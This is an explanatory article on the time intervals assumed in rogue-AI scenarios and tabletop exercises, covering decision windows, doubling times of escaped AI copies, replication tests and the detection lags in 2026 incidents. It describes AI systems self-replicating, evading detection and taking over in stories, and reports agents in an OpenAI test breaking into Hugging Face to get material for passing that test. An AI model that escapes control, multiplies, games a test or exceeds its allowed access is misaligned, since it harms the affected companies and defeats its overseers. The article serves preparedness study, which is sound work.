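# Timing assumptions in published rogue-AI scenarios and tabletop exercises

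## Rogue-AI scenarios, exercises and the time intervals they contain

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of anyone entitled to direct it, whether or not it intends harm. The standard example is a model that copies itself from its developer's servers to machines elsewhere and keeps running there. Researchers, governments and AI companies prepare for such events mainly by writing scenarios and holding tabletop exercises. A scenario describes a possible future as a sequence of dated events. A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which participants play decision-makers facing a scripted crisis.

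Rogue-AI scenarios and tabletop exercises both need assumptions about how quickly the AI spreads, how long it goes unnoticed and when it becomes too late to stop. These assumptions largely determine what a government in the scenario can still do. A cabinet can consult its lawyers and allies if it has a month, but in an afternoon it can only use what is already in place.

### What counts as rogue

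The definition deliberately leaves out intent, although the word "rogue" suggests a mutiny. Ånestrand's *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), a story that branches off from the *AI 2027* scenario by the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, applies the word to self-replicating AI systems that operate without human oversight. Many of these systems still follow the instructions of the people who launched them, but Ånestrand counts them as rogue because nobody controls them any more. Some writers dislike the word altogether. Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026), an article prompted by a run of hacking by well-known AI agents that year, has the subtitle "AI agents don't go rogue".

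Policy documents mostly use the phrase "loss of control", which has no agreed meaning. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed existing definitions in an Apollo Research preparedness playbook and found that they differ on how capable the AI must be and whether anyone can still recover control. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers any system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended. The 2026 International AI Safety Report uses the term only for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) takes that report as its starting point.

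The senators' wording counts an escape as loss of control even if engineers reverse it within the hour. The Safety Report's wording excludes an AI that somebody shuts down on the tenth day with little effort or damage, because the term applies only once recovery has become ruinous. "Ten days after loss of control" can therefore refer to different moments in two sources. The safest starting point for comparing timings is the escape, meaning the first moment at which the AI acts outside its operators' control.

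### Why people use stories and games

No rogue-AI case has run its full course, and most of the partial cases date from 2026. Planners therefore also use scenarios and exercises to estimate how long events might take.

Scenarios are attractive because they force authors to be specific. In *Our first project*, AI Futures Project explained that it wanted to work things out step by step instead of relying on abstractions like doom or utopia. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) described the result as, in essence, rigorously researched science fiction. Both descriptions seem fair. An author who writes that a company noticed an AI's escape also has to say when, and readers can then dispute the date. But this requirement also produces dates that nobody would have defended in isolation, because the next event had to happen on some day.

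A single story also gives one value for each interval rather than a range. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) contrasts *What 2026 Looks Like*, a single-timeline story that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wrote in 2021, with multi-branch sets such as the socio-economic pathways that climate scientists use. Several branches at least let a reader see which outcomes stay the same when an assumption changes, but most rogue-AI stories have only one or two.

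Tabletop exercises come from emergency planning and cybersecurity. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers et al., 2026) describes them as a way for small groups to work through complex, time-constrained scenarios that are hard to reproduce in a classroom. They need far less equipment than a cyber range, a simulated network on which technicians practise defending against attacks, and they suit people in non-technical jobs, such as ministers and senior officials.

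The think tank RAND runs a series of tabletop exercises on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which on one common definition means AI that can do every intellectual task a human can. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that games help when nobody yet knows which factors in a problem matter or how they connect. They also expect US policy on AGI to emerge more from crises than from laws passed ahead of time, so the work officials can do early is contingency planning. Such a game produces a record of the questions the players asked and the tools they found missing. It can't measure how long an AI's escape takes to detect, because the designers choose that number.

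Governments outside the United States now take part in these exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, documents a full-day exercise co-hosted by the Canadian government's Privy Council Office. AI companies run exercises too. According to an Axios story that also ran as Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere are also rehearsing for the public and political revolt that would follow a catastrophe. OpenAI told Axios that it does not treat the scenarios in its own preparedness exercises as inevitable.

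The table below lists the main sources for the intervals. *What if Agent-4 breaks out* (Ånestrand, 2025) compares four other stories: *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World* and *AI and Leviathan*. Two sources belong to the RAND series: *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*.

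| Author or body | Date | Type | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Scenario, with a companion exercise | Give a best guess at the near future and start a debate about it |
| Ånestrand, *What if Agent-4 breaks out* | Spring 2025 | Comparison of four stories | Groundwork for the author's own scenario |
| Ånestrand, *Rogue Replication Timeline* | May 2025 | Scenario | Start a debate about rogue AI |
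| CIGI and Privy Council Office | Spring 2025 (exercise) | Full-day exercise | Work through AI scenarios for national security |
| Smith and colleagues, RAND | October 2025 | Tabletop exercise | Find the plans and tools a US government would need against rogue agents |
| Predd and colleagues, RAND | 2025 | Tabletop exercise | Explore US responses to the development of AGI |
| RAND, Societal Warfare | June 2025 to April 2026 (games) | Tabletop exercise | Explore how adversaries could exploit unrest over AI |
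| Shamir and colleagues, RAND Europe and partners | July 2026 | Tabletop exercises | Help senior European officials engage with AI risks |
| Stix and colleagues, Apollo Research | November 2025 | Policy report | Make "loss of control" usable for policymakers |
| Gruetzemacher | May 2026 | Response framework | Plan for what follows a loss of control |

### The intervals and how they fit together

Every account of an escape contains the same handful of intervals, even when the author never states them.

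The detection lag runs from the start of the escape until someone notices that something is wrong. The attribution lag runs from then until investigators know the cause and whose system it is. The two lags can differ greatly, since people can notice a failing power grid without knowing who is behind it. Slow attribution delays the decision because the right response depends on the culprit. In RAND's exercise, Smith and colleagues report, players who suspected China wanted to act forcefully against it, but responding to a rogue AI required rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. The players saw no way to do both.

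Meanwhile the AI spreads, and scenarios usually describe its rate of spread as a doubling time, the time it takes for the number of running copies to double. Saturation is the level at which a rogue population stops growing because computing power, money or suppression limits it.

The entrenchment point is the moment after which, according to a given source, nobody can regain control, or can do so only through extreme sacrifice. How far the AI has spread often determines this point. If an author places entrenchment at a certain number of copies and growth is steady, halving the doubling time halves the time to entrenchment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, uses "point of no return" for the related stage at which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Mowshowitz concedes that the real loss would probably be gradual, but still finds it useful to speak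 of a point. Setting a deadline requires choosing a point even if control is lost gradually.

Execution time runs from the decision to act until the action takes effect. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment (cutting the AI off from the data centres, networks or power it depends on) from neutralisation (getting rid of it). Only containment has to be complete before the entrenchment point. Neutralisation can take much longer, but lifting containment before neutralisation is complete returns the situation roughly to its starting point.

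What remains for deliberation is the decision window:

*decision window = time from escape to entrenchment − detection lag − attribution lag − execution time*

The nearest equivalent in the literature is what Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window, a short phase in which a capable AI has broken free but has not yet set up redundant infrastructure. Gruetzemacher does not state its length in days. The window corresponds to the first term on the right-hand side, before any subtraction, so a government that treated the whole window as time to think would overestimate how long it had.

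An example with invented numbers shows how much the decision window depends on when entrenchment occurs. Suppose detection takes 5 days, attribution 7 and execution 3, for a total of 15. If entrenchment occurs on day 30, the decision window is 15 days, from day 12, when attribution is complete, to day 27, the last day officials can give the order. If entrenchment occurs on day 14 instead, the window is minus 1 day. Even an order given as soon as attribution is complete would take effect on day 15, one day too late.

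In the first case, a government has time to hold meetings, call a vote in the legislature and telephone its allies. In the second, ordinary procedure fails however fast the officials are, and the natural conclusion is that somebody should hold pre-delegated authority, which is power granted in advance to act under stated conditions without a new decision from the top. The difference in timing is enough to lead to this conclusion, even if the AI's intentions, the quality of the investigators and the damage done are the same in both cases.

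However, pre-delegated authority alone would not change the outcome in the second case, because it removes only the time spent deciding, which was already zero. The holder of the power would also have to use it on suspicion, before attribution is complete, or have machinery in place that cuts the execution time. A circuit-breaker, meaning a prepared, automatic interruption that is quick to trigger and quick to reverse, could do both, but it would sometimes trigger for the wrong reason.

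Predd and colleagues similarly found that real players' recommendations in the Two Moonshots exercise depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual processes.

The subtraction is a simplification that fails in some cases. It assumes that the steps happen one after another, but Smith and colleagues record players looking for "no-regret" measures that make sense whoever the attacker is, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. Those measures don't have to wait for attribution, so the window for them in the 14-day case is 6 days. If nobody ever detects the escape, there is no window. The formula also counts from the day of the escape, so it can't be applied to the "slow capture" that Gruetzemacher describes, in which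 institutions come to depend on AI over years until they can't do without it.

### Arrival dates are a separate question

People often confuse the year in which AI capable of all this will exist with how long a crisis lasts once it starts, and the word "timelines" encourages this. Ånestrand, comparing the four stories, discusses both a date and a duration under that heading: in one story AGI arrives around 2029, and in another the AI eliminates humanity within a month of its arrival. Mowshowitz lists six different things that people may be counting down to, including a particular capability, the point of no return and everyone's death.

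Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have swung widely. *AI 2027* had AI fully automating coding in early 2027. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed the group's median for that milestone back by roughly three to five years, mainly because the forecasters had changed their modelling. By the following spring, Kokotajlo's median had moved forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The milestones are not identical, but the direction of each revision is clear enough. An emergency planner following these forecasts would have changed the year in the plan three times but had no reason to change the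 number of hours it allows a minister.

Takeoff, the time AI needs to get from one level of ability to a much higher one, adds to the confusion because it is also a duration. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence, which *AI 2027* fits into one year, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. These estimates concern research inside AI companies, not how long a bank's security team takes to notice an intruder.

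RAND's rogue-agent exercise sets its date separately from the time that passes within it. According to Smith and colleagues, the exercise takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, and a week of game time separates its two turns. Game time is the time that passes in the story, not the two hours the players spend in the room. Moving the exercise to 2035 would not change the one-week interval.

The year in which an AI escapes can affect the intervals that follow. An AI that escapes later will probably be more capable, which could mean faster spread and a longer detection lag. Governments will also have had more time to build monitoring and shutdown systems, which would shorten the lags in their response. Ånestrand makes the second point about *AI and Leviathan*, where slower progress leaves the world better prepared. Which effect is larger depends on how fast the escaped copies can multiply.

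## How fast escaped AI agents are assumed to multiply

Rogue-AI scenarios rarely state how many copies of the AI are running on a given day, but Ånestrand's *Rogue Replication Timeline* does. It gives about 100,000 running copies, or instances, in November 2026, about 1 million by April 2027 and 1.7 million in mid-2027. Readers can use these figures to calculate a doubling time and compare it with computer worms, tests of real models and scenarios in which the AI spreads far faster.

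### The Rogue Replication Timeline

In the original *AI 2027*, the safety team at a fictional company called OpenBrain finds in January 2027 that its model Agent-2 might be able to survive and replicate if it escaped, though how well it would do over the following weeks is "unknown and in doubt". Ånestrand's scenario brings this ability forward by about a year. The first AI able to copy itself across rented cloud computers without human help appears in early 2026. The first wave of rogue AIs comes about six months later, when somebody releases a sufficiently capable model for anyone to download. Some users deploy it carelessly, while others deliberately launch it with instructions to replicate, often with some cryptocurrency to pay for its first computers.

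The number of copies grows exponentially for the first few months, while governments are still assembling teams to track them. By November, about 70% of the 100,000 copies exist to earn money and 20% to conduct cyberwarfare. Another 7% have various aims, in some cases doing whatever they want, and 3% have destructive goals. Money-making copies are the most common partly because the people who launch them fund them, and partly because they spend most of their income on more computing power. The destructive share stays small because governments and AI companies concentrate on shutting those copies down.

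China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, and the US government responds by letting its own copies of Agent-2 conduct cyberattacks autonomously. Within a month, Agent-2's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) are on sale on the dark web. Copies of this stronger model replace most of the existing rogue AIs, and the total reaches about 1 million by April. Growth then slows, with the total at 1.7 million by the middle of the year, as governments hurriedly set up international monitoring.

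### A doubling every 45 days

The population of escaped agents grows from 100,000 in November to 1 million in April. That is about 3.3 doublings in about 150 days, or one every 45 days on average. Between April and mid-2027, the population grows by a factor of only 1.7, which is about three quarters of a doubling in two to three months, so the doubling time lengthens to between 80 and 120 days.

Growth before November is harder to reconstruct, because Ånestrand does not state how many copies people launched at the start. If the population grew from a single copy launched in June, it would have had to double every nine days to reach 100,000 by November. If it doubled every 45 days from the beginning, it must have started with about 10,000 copies. The story has many people launching AIs independently, so the starting number and doubling time presumably fall between these two cases. Some of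 the early growth therefore comes from humans starting new copies, and that part depends on how many people download a model and decide to set it loose rather than on any property of the AI.

The 45-day doubling time is also only a rough average, because the arrival of Agent-2 probably made the number of copies jump in February and March. Even so, it is slow for software. A population that doubles every 45 days grows by about 11% in a week, the time between the two turns of RAND's rogue-agent exercise. A government that wasted two weeks would face about a quarter more copies, which would make the problem larger but not different in kind.

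### Copying the model is the quick part

The large size of model files would not make rogue AIs slow to multiply. *AI 2027* gives the size of Agent-2's weights as 2.5 terabytes, which would take about 42 minutes to copy at one gigabyte per second. In the scenario, the active part of China's theft of the weights takes less than two hours.

The 2.5-terabyte file size is a little doubtful. *AI 2027* describes the file as 5 trillion parameters at half precision, which normally uses two bytes per parameter, so the file would be 10 terabytes. Copying it would then take about 2 hours and 47 minutes, or a little over a day on a connection ten times slower. Both times are far shorter than 45 days.

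At 42 minutes per doubling, one AI could become 100,000 in under 12 hours if copying were the only constraint and every copy immediately began sending another. Ånestrand allows about five months for the first 100,000, even with many people helping.

A May 2026 experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, found a similar result for a fuller version of the task. It tested whether models could break into deliberately vulnerable machines, install a working AI there and have that copy repeat the process. Several could, though the open models failed in most attempts. According to the website Live in the Future, a successful copy took about 50 minutes. The commercial models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a freely available model instead of copying themselves.

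Forty-five days is about 1,300 times as long as 50 minutes. The test network supplied machines that were easy to break into and powerful enough to run the model, and no owner was trying to take them back. A real escaped agent would have to find such machines, pay for them and keep them, which must account for most of the difference.

### What slows the growth

Exponential growth continues only while each copy finds conditions as good as its predecessors did. The usual way to describe growth that runs out of room is the logistic equation:

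*growth per day = r × N × (1 − N/K)*

Here *N* is the number of copies, *r* is the unconstrained growth rate, and *K* is the maximum number of copies. When *N* is small compared with *K*, the bracket is close to 1 and the population grows nearly exponentially. When *N* is half of *K*, the growth rate per copy is half of *r*. When *N* reaches *K*, new copies only replace those that disappear.

Ånestrand put the ceiling at "a few million instances at most" in reply to a reader who thought the scenario underestimated rogue AIs. Ånestrand had at first expected larger effects, but concluded that Agent-2 is too big for the population to go higher. The three published counts are consistent with this ceiling. A logistic curve through all of them levels off at between two and three million, with a doubling time of a little under 40 days when growth is unobstructed. This fit is not evidence that the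 forecast is right, since a curve with three adjustable numbers will pass through almost any three points that level off.

#### Computing hardware

A model has to be loaded into the memory of suitable chips to run. The H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that forecasters use as a unit of computing power, has 80 gigabytes of memory in its standard version, so a 2.5-terabyte model needs about 32 of them to load. A million separately installed copies of Agent-2 would therefore occupy 32 million H100s. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by December 2027, so the rogue population would need about a third of that total.

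That is an upper estimate. The forecast measures processing speed, not memory, and one set of weights can serve many instances at the same time. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, the successor to Agent-2, on 6% of its computing power, so all of it could run about 3.3 million copies. The 1.7 million rogue AIs of mid-2027 would need roughly half as much computing power as OpenBrain has if they ran a model of that size at the same speed, about 30 times human speed, and less if they ran more slowly.

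An "instance" can be one of many copies sharing an installation or a separate installation, and Ånestrand does not state which the counts refer to. A thousand instances that share one installation all stop when somebody unplugs it, whereas a thousand separate installations are far harder to remove but need many more chips. The number of installations is therefore more useful for planning a shutdown.

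#### Size of the model

A smaller model would raise the ceiling. If the same abilities fitted into a tenth of the hardware, the world's chips could hold ten times as many copies, and the population could double another 3.3 times, which would take about five months at Ånestrand's pace. This weakens any fixed ceiling, because AI developers are constantly making models cheaper to run. *AI 2027* cites an estimate that the price of a given level of ability falls about 50-fold each year. Cheaper models are often smaller, though price and size don't necessarily fall at the same rate.

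Small models already have some of the relevant skills. In Palisade Research's test, the smaller of two open models ran on a single data-centre chip and replicated more often than the larger one. A small model that can copy itself onto an unprotected machine may still be poor at earning money or avoiding investigators for months. But a ceiling calculated from the size of the best model in 2027 does not apply to every rogue AI that might exist by 2028.

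#### Money

An AI that rents its computers can survive by earning just enough to cover its rent, but it has to earn more than that to multiply. If each copy pays for a month in advance and spends all its profit on new copies, the average copy must earn about 1.6 times its rent every month for the number of copies to double every 45 days. Those earnings are what remains after deducting whatever the copy sends to the person who launched it.

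The margin would probably shrink as the population grew. A hundred thousand AIs would compete with one another for freelance work and people to defraud, and their demand for computing power would push up its price. In Ånestrand's story, governments add to the pressure by making it a crime to pay or help rogue AIs. They also require cloud companies to check their customers' identities, although many rogue AIs get around the checks. Eventually income per copy falls to the cost of renting computing power, and growth stops even if plenty of chips are still available.

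For a while, escaped agents can steal instead of earning money, and crime also provides part of the income in Ånestrand's story. Theft makes early growth much faster, but it gives the victims a reason to investigate.

#### Suppression

The published counts are net of copies that have been shut down. Doubling every 45 days means net growth of about 1.5% a day. If governments and companies could remove an extra 1.5% of the copies each day, the population would stop growing. That would mean finding about 1,500 more copies a day in a population of 100,000, and about 15,000 more in a population of a million growing at the same rate.

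An organised effort could conceivably do this, though it would be hard. Nobody could do it against a population that doubled every 50 minutes, because holding it level would mean removing half of all the copies every 50 minutes. Whether hunting down individual copies makes sense therefore depends on the doubling time. In Ånestrand's story, the hunters go after the most harmful AIs and never catch up with the rest. Eliminating every copy would require shutting down most of the world's data centres, which the governments in the story consider economically unfeasible.

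### A billion devices in fifteen minutes

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a 2022 short story by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, removes nearly all of these limits within a few days. An AI that comes to identify with "Clippy" escapes overnight from a company's training run to a single cloud machine, where it runs very slowly. It gets money by exploiting a flaw in a cryptocurrency, and by Sunday it is spending several hundred million dollars on cloud computing at a rate of $50 million an hour. At that rate the money lasts only hours, so the AI can't grow much further by renting.

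Clippy then finds a flaw in Linux, which runs most servers and many household devices, and takes over about 1 billion machines without paying for any of them. The infection spreads over the public internet in 15 minutes, a pace the narrator calls "rather sedate". Going from one machine to a billion takes about 30 doublings, an average of one every 30 seconds.

Thirty seconds is far shorter than 45 days, but some real software has spread even faster. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. In July 2001, the Code Red worm infected about 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours, doubling roughly every 37 minutes in its early phase. In January 2003, the Slammer worm infected at least 75,000 machines, doubling every 8.5 seconds at first. David Moore and colleagues found that it reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

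Slammer, the fastest worm on record, grew exponentially only briefly before it ran into limits. At its initial pace, it would have gone from one machine to 75,000 in about two minutes and 20 seconds. It took several times as long because its copies clogged the networks they were using and increasingly hit machines that were already infected.

Gwern's 15 minutes is therefore a reasonable speed for a worm, but Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte network packet, and every machine with the vulnerable database software could run it. The weights of Agent-2 are about six billion times as large. Most machines that such a model might break into could not run it, so it could spread only to vulnerable machines with enough specialised chips. Those machines are expensive, so their owners have good reason to notice when somebody else is using them. In Ånestrand's story, a cloud provider notices the unusually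 heavy workloads but keeps quiet and sells the model.

Gwern deals with the problem by compressing the AI. The weights that first escape take up 50 terabytes, and a lightly compressed version is 1% of that size and supposedly fits on ordinary smartphones. That is still 500 gigabytes, far more than the working memory of any phone sold in 2026. Sending that much data in 15 minutes would also require a connection of more than 4 gigabits per second to every device. Only a small program that gains access to each device could spread that quickly, with the models arriving later. The story also includes much smaller special-purpose versions, which could plausibly run on weak devices, but these are not copies of the full AI in any useful sense.

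However, a worm could spread to computers that can't run an AI model by running the model on other machines. According to the Rogue AI Agent Tracker, a small website that scores research and news on agents' ability to operate outside human control, researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere built an AI-driven worm and released it on a closed network of 33 machines. It spread on its own and ran its model on the infected machines that had graphics processors, the chips AI models usually run on. Such a worm can infect many ordinary computers, but they all depend on the few that can run the model. An agent could also use a commercial model over the internet and copy only its own small control program. It would then need no special chips, but the company running the model could cut off its access.

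The table compares these speeds. Worm researchers measured the figures for Slammer and Code Red. The others are calculated from numbers in the sources, and the figure for Palisade's test assumes that every attempt succeeds.

| Case | What multiplies | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | A 404-byte program | 8.5 seconds at first |
| Gwern's story | Infected devices | About 30 seconds |
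| Code Red, 2001 | A small program | About 37 minutes |
| Palisade Research, 2026 | A working AI on vulnerable test machines | About 50 minutes at best |
| Ånestrand, November 2026 to April 2027 | Running AI instances | About 45 days |
| Ånestrand, April to mid-2027 | Running AI instances | About 80 to 120 days |

The 50-minute and 45-day figures in the table differ because the first reflects how quickly an AI can get onto machines and the second how quickly it can earn enough to keep running on them. Scenarios that treat a rogue AI as a worm assume doubling times of minutes or hours. Ånestrand treats it more like a business that has to pay its bills, and arrives at weeks. The business comparison fits a large model better, at least until the AI can run on hardware that nobody is watching. A rogue AI might also spread quickly through poorly defended machines and then grow slowly once those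 are used up, in which case no single doubling time would describe its growth.

### What tests of real models have found

Evaluators have mostly run separate tests for each skill that replication requires. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a set of tests called RepliBench, which covers obtaining a model's weights, acquiring computing power and money, installing copies and keeping them running. In 2025 AISI found that the best model it tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least once in ten attempts on more than half of the tasks in 15 of the 20 task families. The models it tested could start new instances on rented cloud machines, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

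AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reported that models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests use controlled, simplified environments, and AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computers.

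To replicate, an escaped AI has to complete a whole chain of tasks and repeat it for every generation, so a 60% success rate on separate tasks does not mean a 60% chance of replicating. If it needed five independent steps and managed each one 60% of the time, it would complete all five in about 8% of attempts. It could keep trying, so a low success rate would slow the growth without necessarily stopping it, but repeated failures would also give defenders more to notice.

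METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* examined AI agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that these agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against an active effort to shut them down. In terms of the logistic equation, the agents could produce a first copy, but determined defenders could probably remove copies faster than new ones appeared.

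AISI, METR and Palisade all reached these results before the models of late 2026 existed, so the weaknesses they describe may be smaller now. However, Ånestrand expects rogue AIs to trail the frontier by a few months. The first wave in the story starts with a model that anyone can download, and AISI put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. Tests of the leading models therefore give some advance warning of what an open model will be able to do.

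In *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI*, Ånestrand planned to write scenarios, wait a few months and see what came true. The *Rogue Replication Timeline* placed its first wave in mid-2026. By mid-June, the Rogue AI Agent Tracker had recorded no public outbreak and no agent that had acquired new infrastructure by itself or persisted for long in the wild. Its best estimate then was that self-sustaining agents would arrive in mid-August. By the end of November, nothing close to 100,000 rogue copies was publicly known. Such a population would have been hard to overlook, since in the story the public knows about the copies and briefly panics.

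The forecast's starting date was therefore wrong, or at least too early. Its growth rate remains untested, because nobody has yet observed a self-sustaining population of rogue AIs long enough to measure its doubling time. If one appears, the first counts will include only the copies people have found.

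## How long detection and attribution take, in scenarios and in the incidents of 2026

Nobody can respond to an escaped AI until somebody notices it, and most governments would hesitate to take drastic action before they knew whose it was. In rogue-AI stories, people tend to learn of the escape either at once or too late. Until the summer of 2026, there was little evidence to check either assumption against. Then AI agents under test broke into outside systems several times within a few months, and investigators published the dates, some to the minute. It took between about three days and almost eight weeks for anybody to recognise the problem.

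### What authors assume about notice

In *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, an AI called U3 escapes onto the internet from a poorly secured cloud server without anyone finding out. The escaped copies work with the U3 that its developer still uses, and later release engineered pathogens in 30 major cities. Gwern's Clippy also escapes undetected, and humanity is gone within a month of Clippy's arrival. In both stories the AI is entrenched before anyone detects it, so there is never a time when people know about the escape and can still stop it. It therefore makes little difference how well a government responds, or whether a shutdown takes an hour or a month.

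At the other extreme, detection and attribution take practically no time in *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*. On 26 December, the head of Google DeepMind announces that the company's most advanced AI has escaped and that the company will now concentrate on disabling it. The early announcement leaves the whole period before entrenchment for deciding and acting, but the government still does not keep up with events. The AI telephones the US president with demands at New Year, and it takes about a week for an executive order to set up a "Superintelligence Defense Initiative".

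Escaped AIs are also common knowledge in *AI and Leviathan* and in Ånestrand's *Rogue Replication Timeline*, where the first ones are fairly weak. Ånestrand planned for the much stronger Agent-4 to escape too. Its developer would discover the escape, and the AI would then lie low to avoid provoking something like a worldwide shutdown of AI chips. A government in that position would know whose AI had escaped but not where it was running. It would have to search before it could act, and the search would use up the time saved on detection.

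People can also notice the damage and blame the wrong party. Players in RAND's rogue-agent exercise suspected China and learned the cause only after a week of game time. U3 stirs up conflict between the United States and China before it attacks. In Gwern's story, some governments treat an attempted internet lockdown as a Western provocation and an act of war. Misplaced blame delays attribution, and it can also delay execution if a shutdown needs the wrongly accused country's help.

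The choice between these assumptions can matter more than anything the officials in a scenario do. Suppose an AI becomes entrenched on day 14 and a shutdown takes 3 days. If the developer announces the escape on the first day, officials have 11 days to decide. If they see the damage on the first day but blame a foreign state for a week, they have 4 days. If nobody notices until day 11, they have no time left to decide.

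### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was running them on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. They were looking for material that would help them pass the test, and nobody had told them to attack a company. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The times of the first and last recovered actions come from Hugging Face's reconstruction, as quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

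| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | The agents reach the public internet |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face could later recover |
| 11 July, 04:38 | The agents first extract data from Hugging Face's production systems, the live systems that serve its users |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, on the day Hugging Face cuts off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
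| 19 July, 12:03 | A security alert at OpenAI leads staff to the company's own agents |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The recovered activity lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent the last two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's alert came almost six days after the last recovered action, and the company learned what its agents had done about a week after that action. Counting from when the agents reached the internet, OpenAI took eleven and a half days to notice and about twelve to connect the intrusion to its agents. The FBI heard of the intrusion before OpenAI noticed anything, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

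The agents moved much faster than the people looking for them. In less than 13 hours over a weekend, they went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover had been part of the problem.

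Hugging Face could shut the agents out without knowing who was running them, but it could not stop them at the source, and OpenAI kept running the same evaluation for another six days. On 19 July its agents were gaining administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, and this set off the alert, not anything at Hugging Face. OpenAI began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later, before anyone there had linked them to Hugging Face. It reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, then found one version it had missed and stopped it on 29 July.

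Attribution mattered less to the two companies' immediate defences than the decision-window formula implies, because each could protect its own systems as soon as it noticed something wrong. The delay still mattered because the only organisation able to stop the activity everywhere did not know that it needed to.

#### Where the accounts differ

The most important disagreement is over when Hugging Face detected the attack. Its own notice of Thursday 16 July puts detection "earlier this week", which normally means Monday 13 July or later. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, retelling a Wall Street Journal report, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on 13 July, detection would fall on 11 July, the day the agents got in. Both accounts can be right only if the Journal counted some of the later clean-up as part of the attack.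 Hugging Face could therefore have taken anywhere from a few hours to about two and a half days to detect the attack.

The length of the incident depends on where an account starts. The Journal's figure of about ten days runs from the intrusion on 11 July to OpenAI's confirmation. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that Hugging Face also had to correct its own description of the attack's length, which was four and a half days for the whole campaign but two and a half inside its infrastructure.

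Sources also disagree on when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI in August, while OpenAI's later report gives 17 July. OpenAI wrote as a worried customer, asking whether the breach had affected its data.

#### Warnings that came earlier

These disagreements change the lags by a day or two. A bigger uncertainty is whether to measure them from July or from an earlier date. OpenAI's report records agents getting onto the internet without permission on 26 May, and an internal team saw instances of this around the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the on-call staff decided the run did not need to stop. Another alert on 5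 July led OpenAI to take a compromised internal system offline. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and within a day agents were on the internet again.

How long OpenAI took to detect the escape depends on the starting date. It took eleven and a half days counting from 8 July, but counting from 26 May, OpenAI noticed almost immediately and then took 55 days to learn where the escape had led. The count from May shows that an organisation can detect something without understanding it. OpenAI writes that in early July the significance of the agents' behaviour was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. It also accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

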